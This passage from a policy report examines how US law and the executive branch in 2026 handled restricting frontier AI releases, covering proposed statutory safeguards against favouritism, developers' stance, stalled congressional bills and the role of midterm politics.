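A statute could also specify in advance which models it covers, what a developer must show and how the developer can appeal. Without such rules, favouritism is hard to prove or rule out. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The center wants Congress to let a president temporarily restrict a model, provided the government discloses the restriction, the courts can review it and Congress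 can overturn it.

Large developers have some reason to agree. Anthropic said during the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June and that Altman met congressional leaders that week. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was, might well prefer strict but predictable rules to mild ones that an official can change with a phone call.

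The executive branch had the advantage of speed. Congress had passed no law regulating frontier models when Mythos appeared, and it passed none in the months that followed. Two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, address parts of the problem, but on 28 September News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that a government without a settled process will improvise under pressure when an attack comes, and will probably overreach. They published that warning on 26 May, 17 days before the letter to Anthropic.

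### Did the midterms matter?

Trump had electoral reasons to look tougher on AI. Axios described him in May as caught between the industry and growing hostility to AI, including within his own party. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought his falling poll numbers might tempt him to try "AI populism". Bannon's letter showed that Trump could regulate AI without losing his most loyal supporters, which may help explain why he revived the order so soon after cancelling it.

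But the administration did little to get credit from voters for what it had done. Trump signed the June order in private, and officials kept the framework secret through the campaign. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported this on 10 September. In the Reuters and Ipsos survey from early October, most voters thought the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. A government trying to win over worried voters would presumably have told them about its rules.

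The September event looks more like an appeal to voters, since it took place in public five weeks before the election. It produced an accord with the companies and a new name for AI. In June, when the government did force a developer to act, few voters were paying attention, and the pressure had come mostly from officials and at least one other company.
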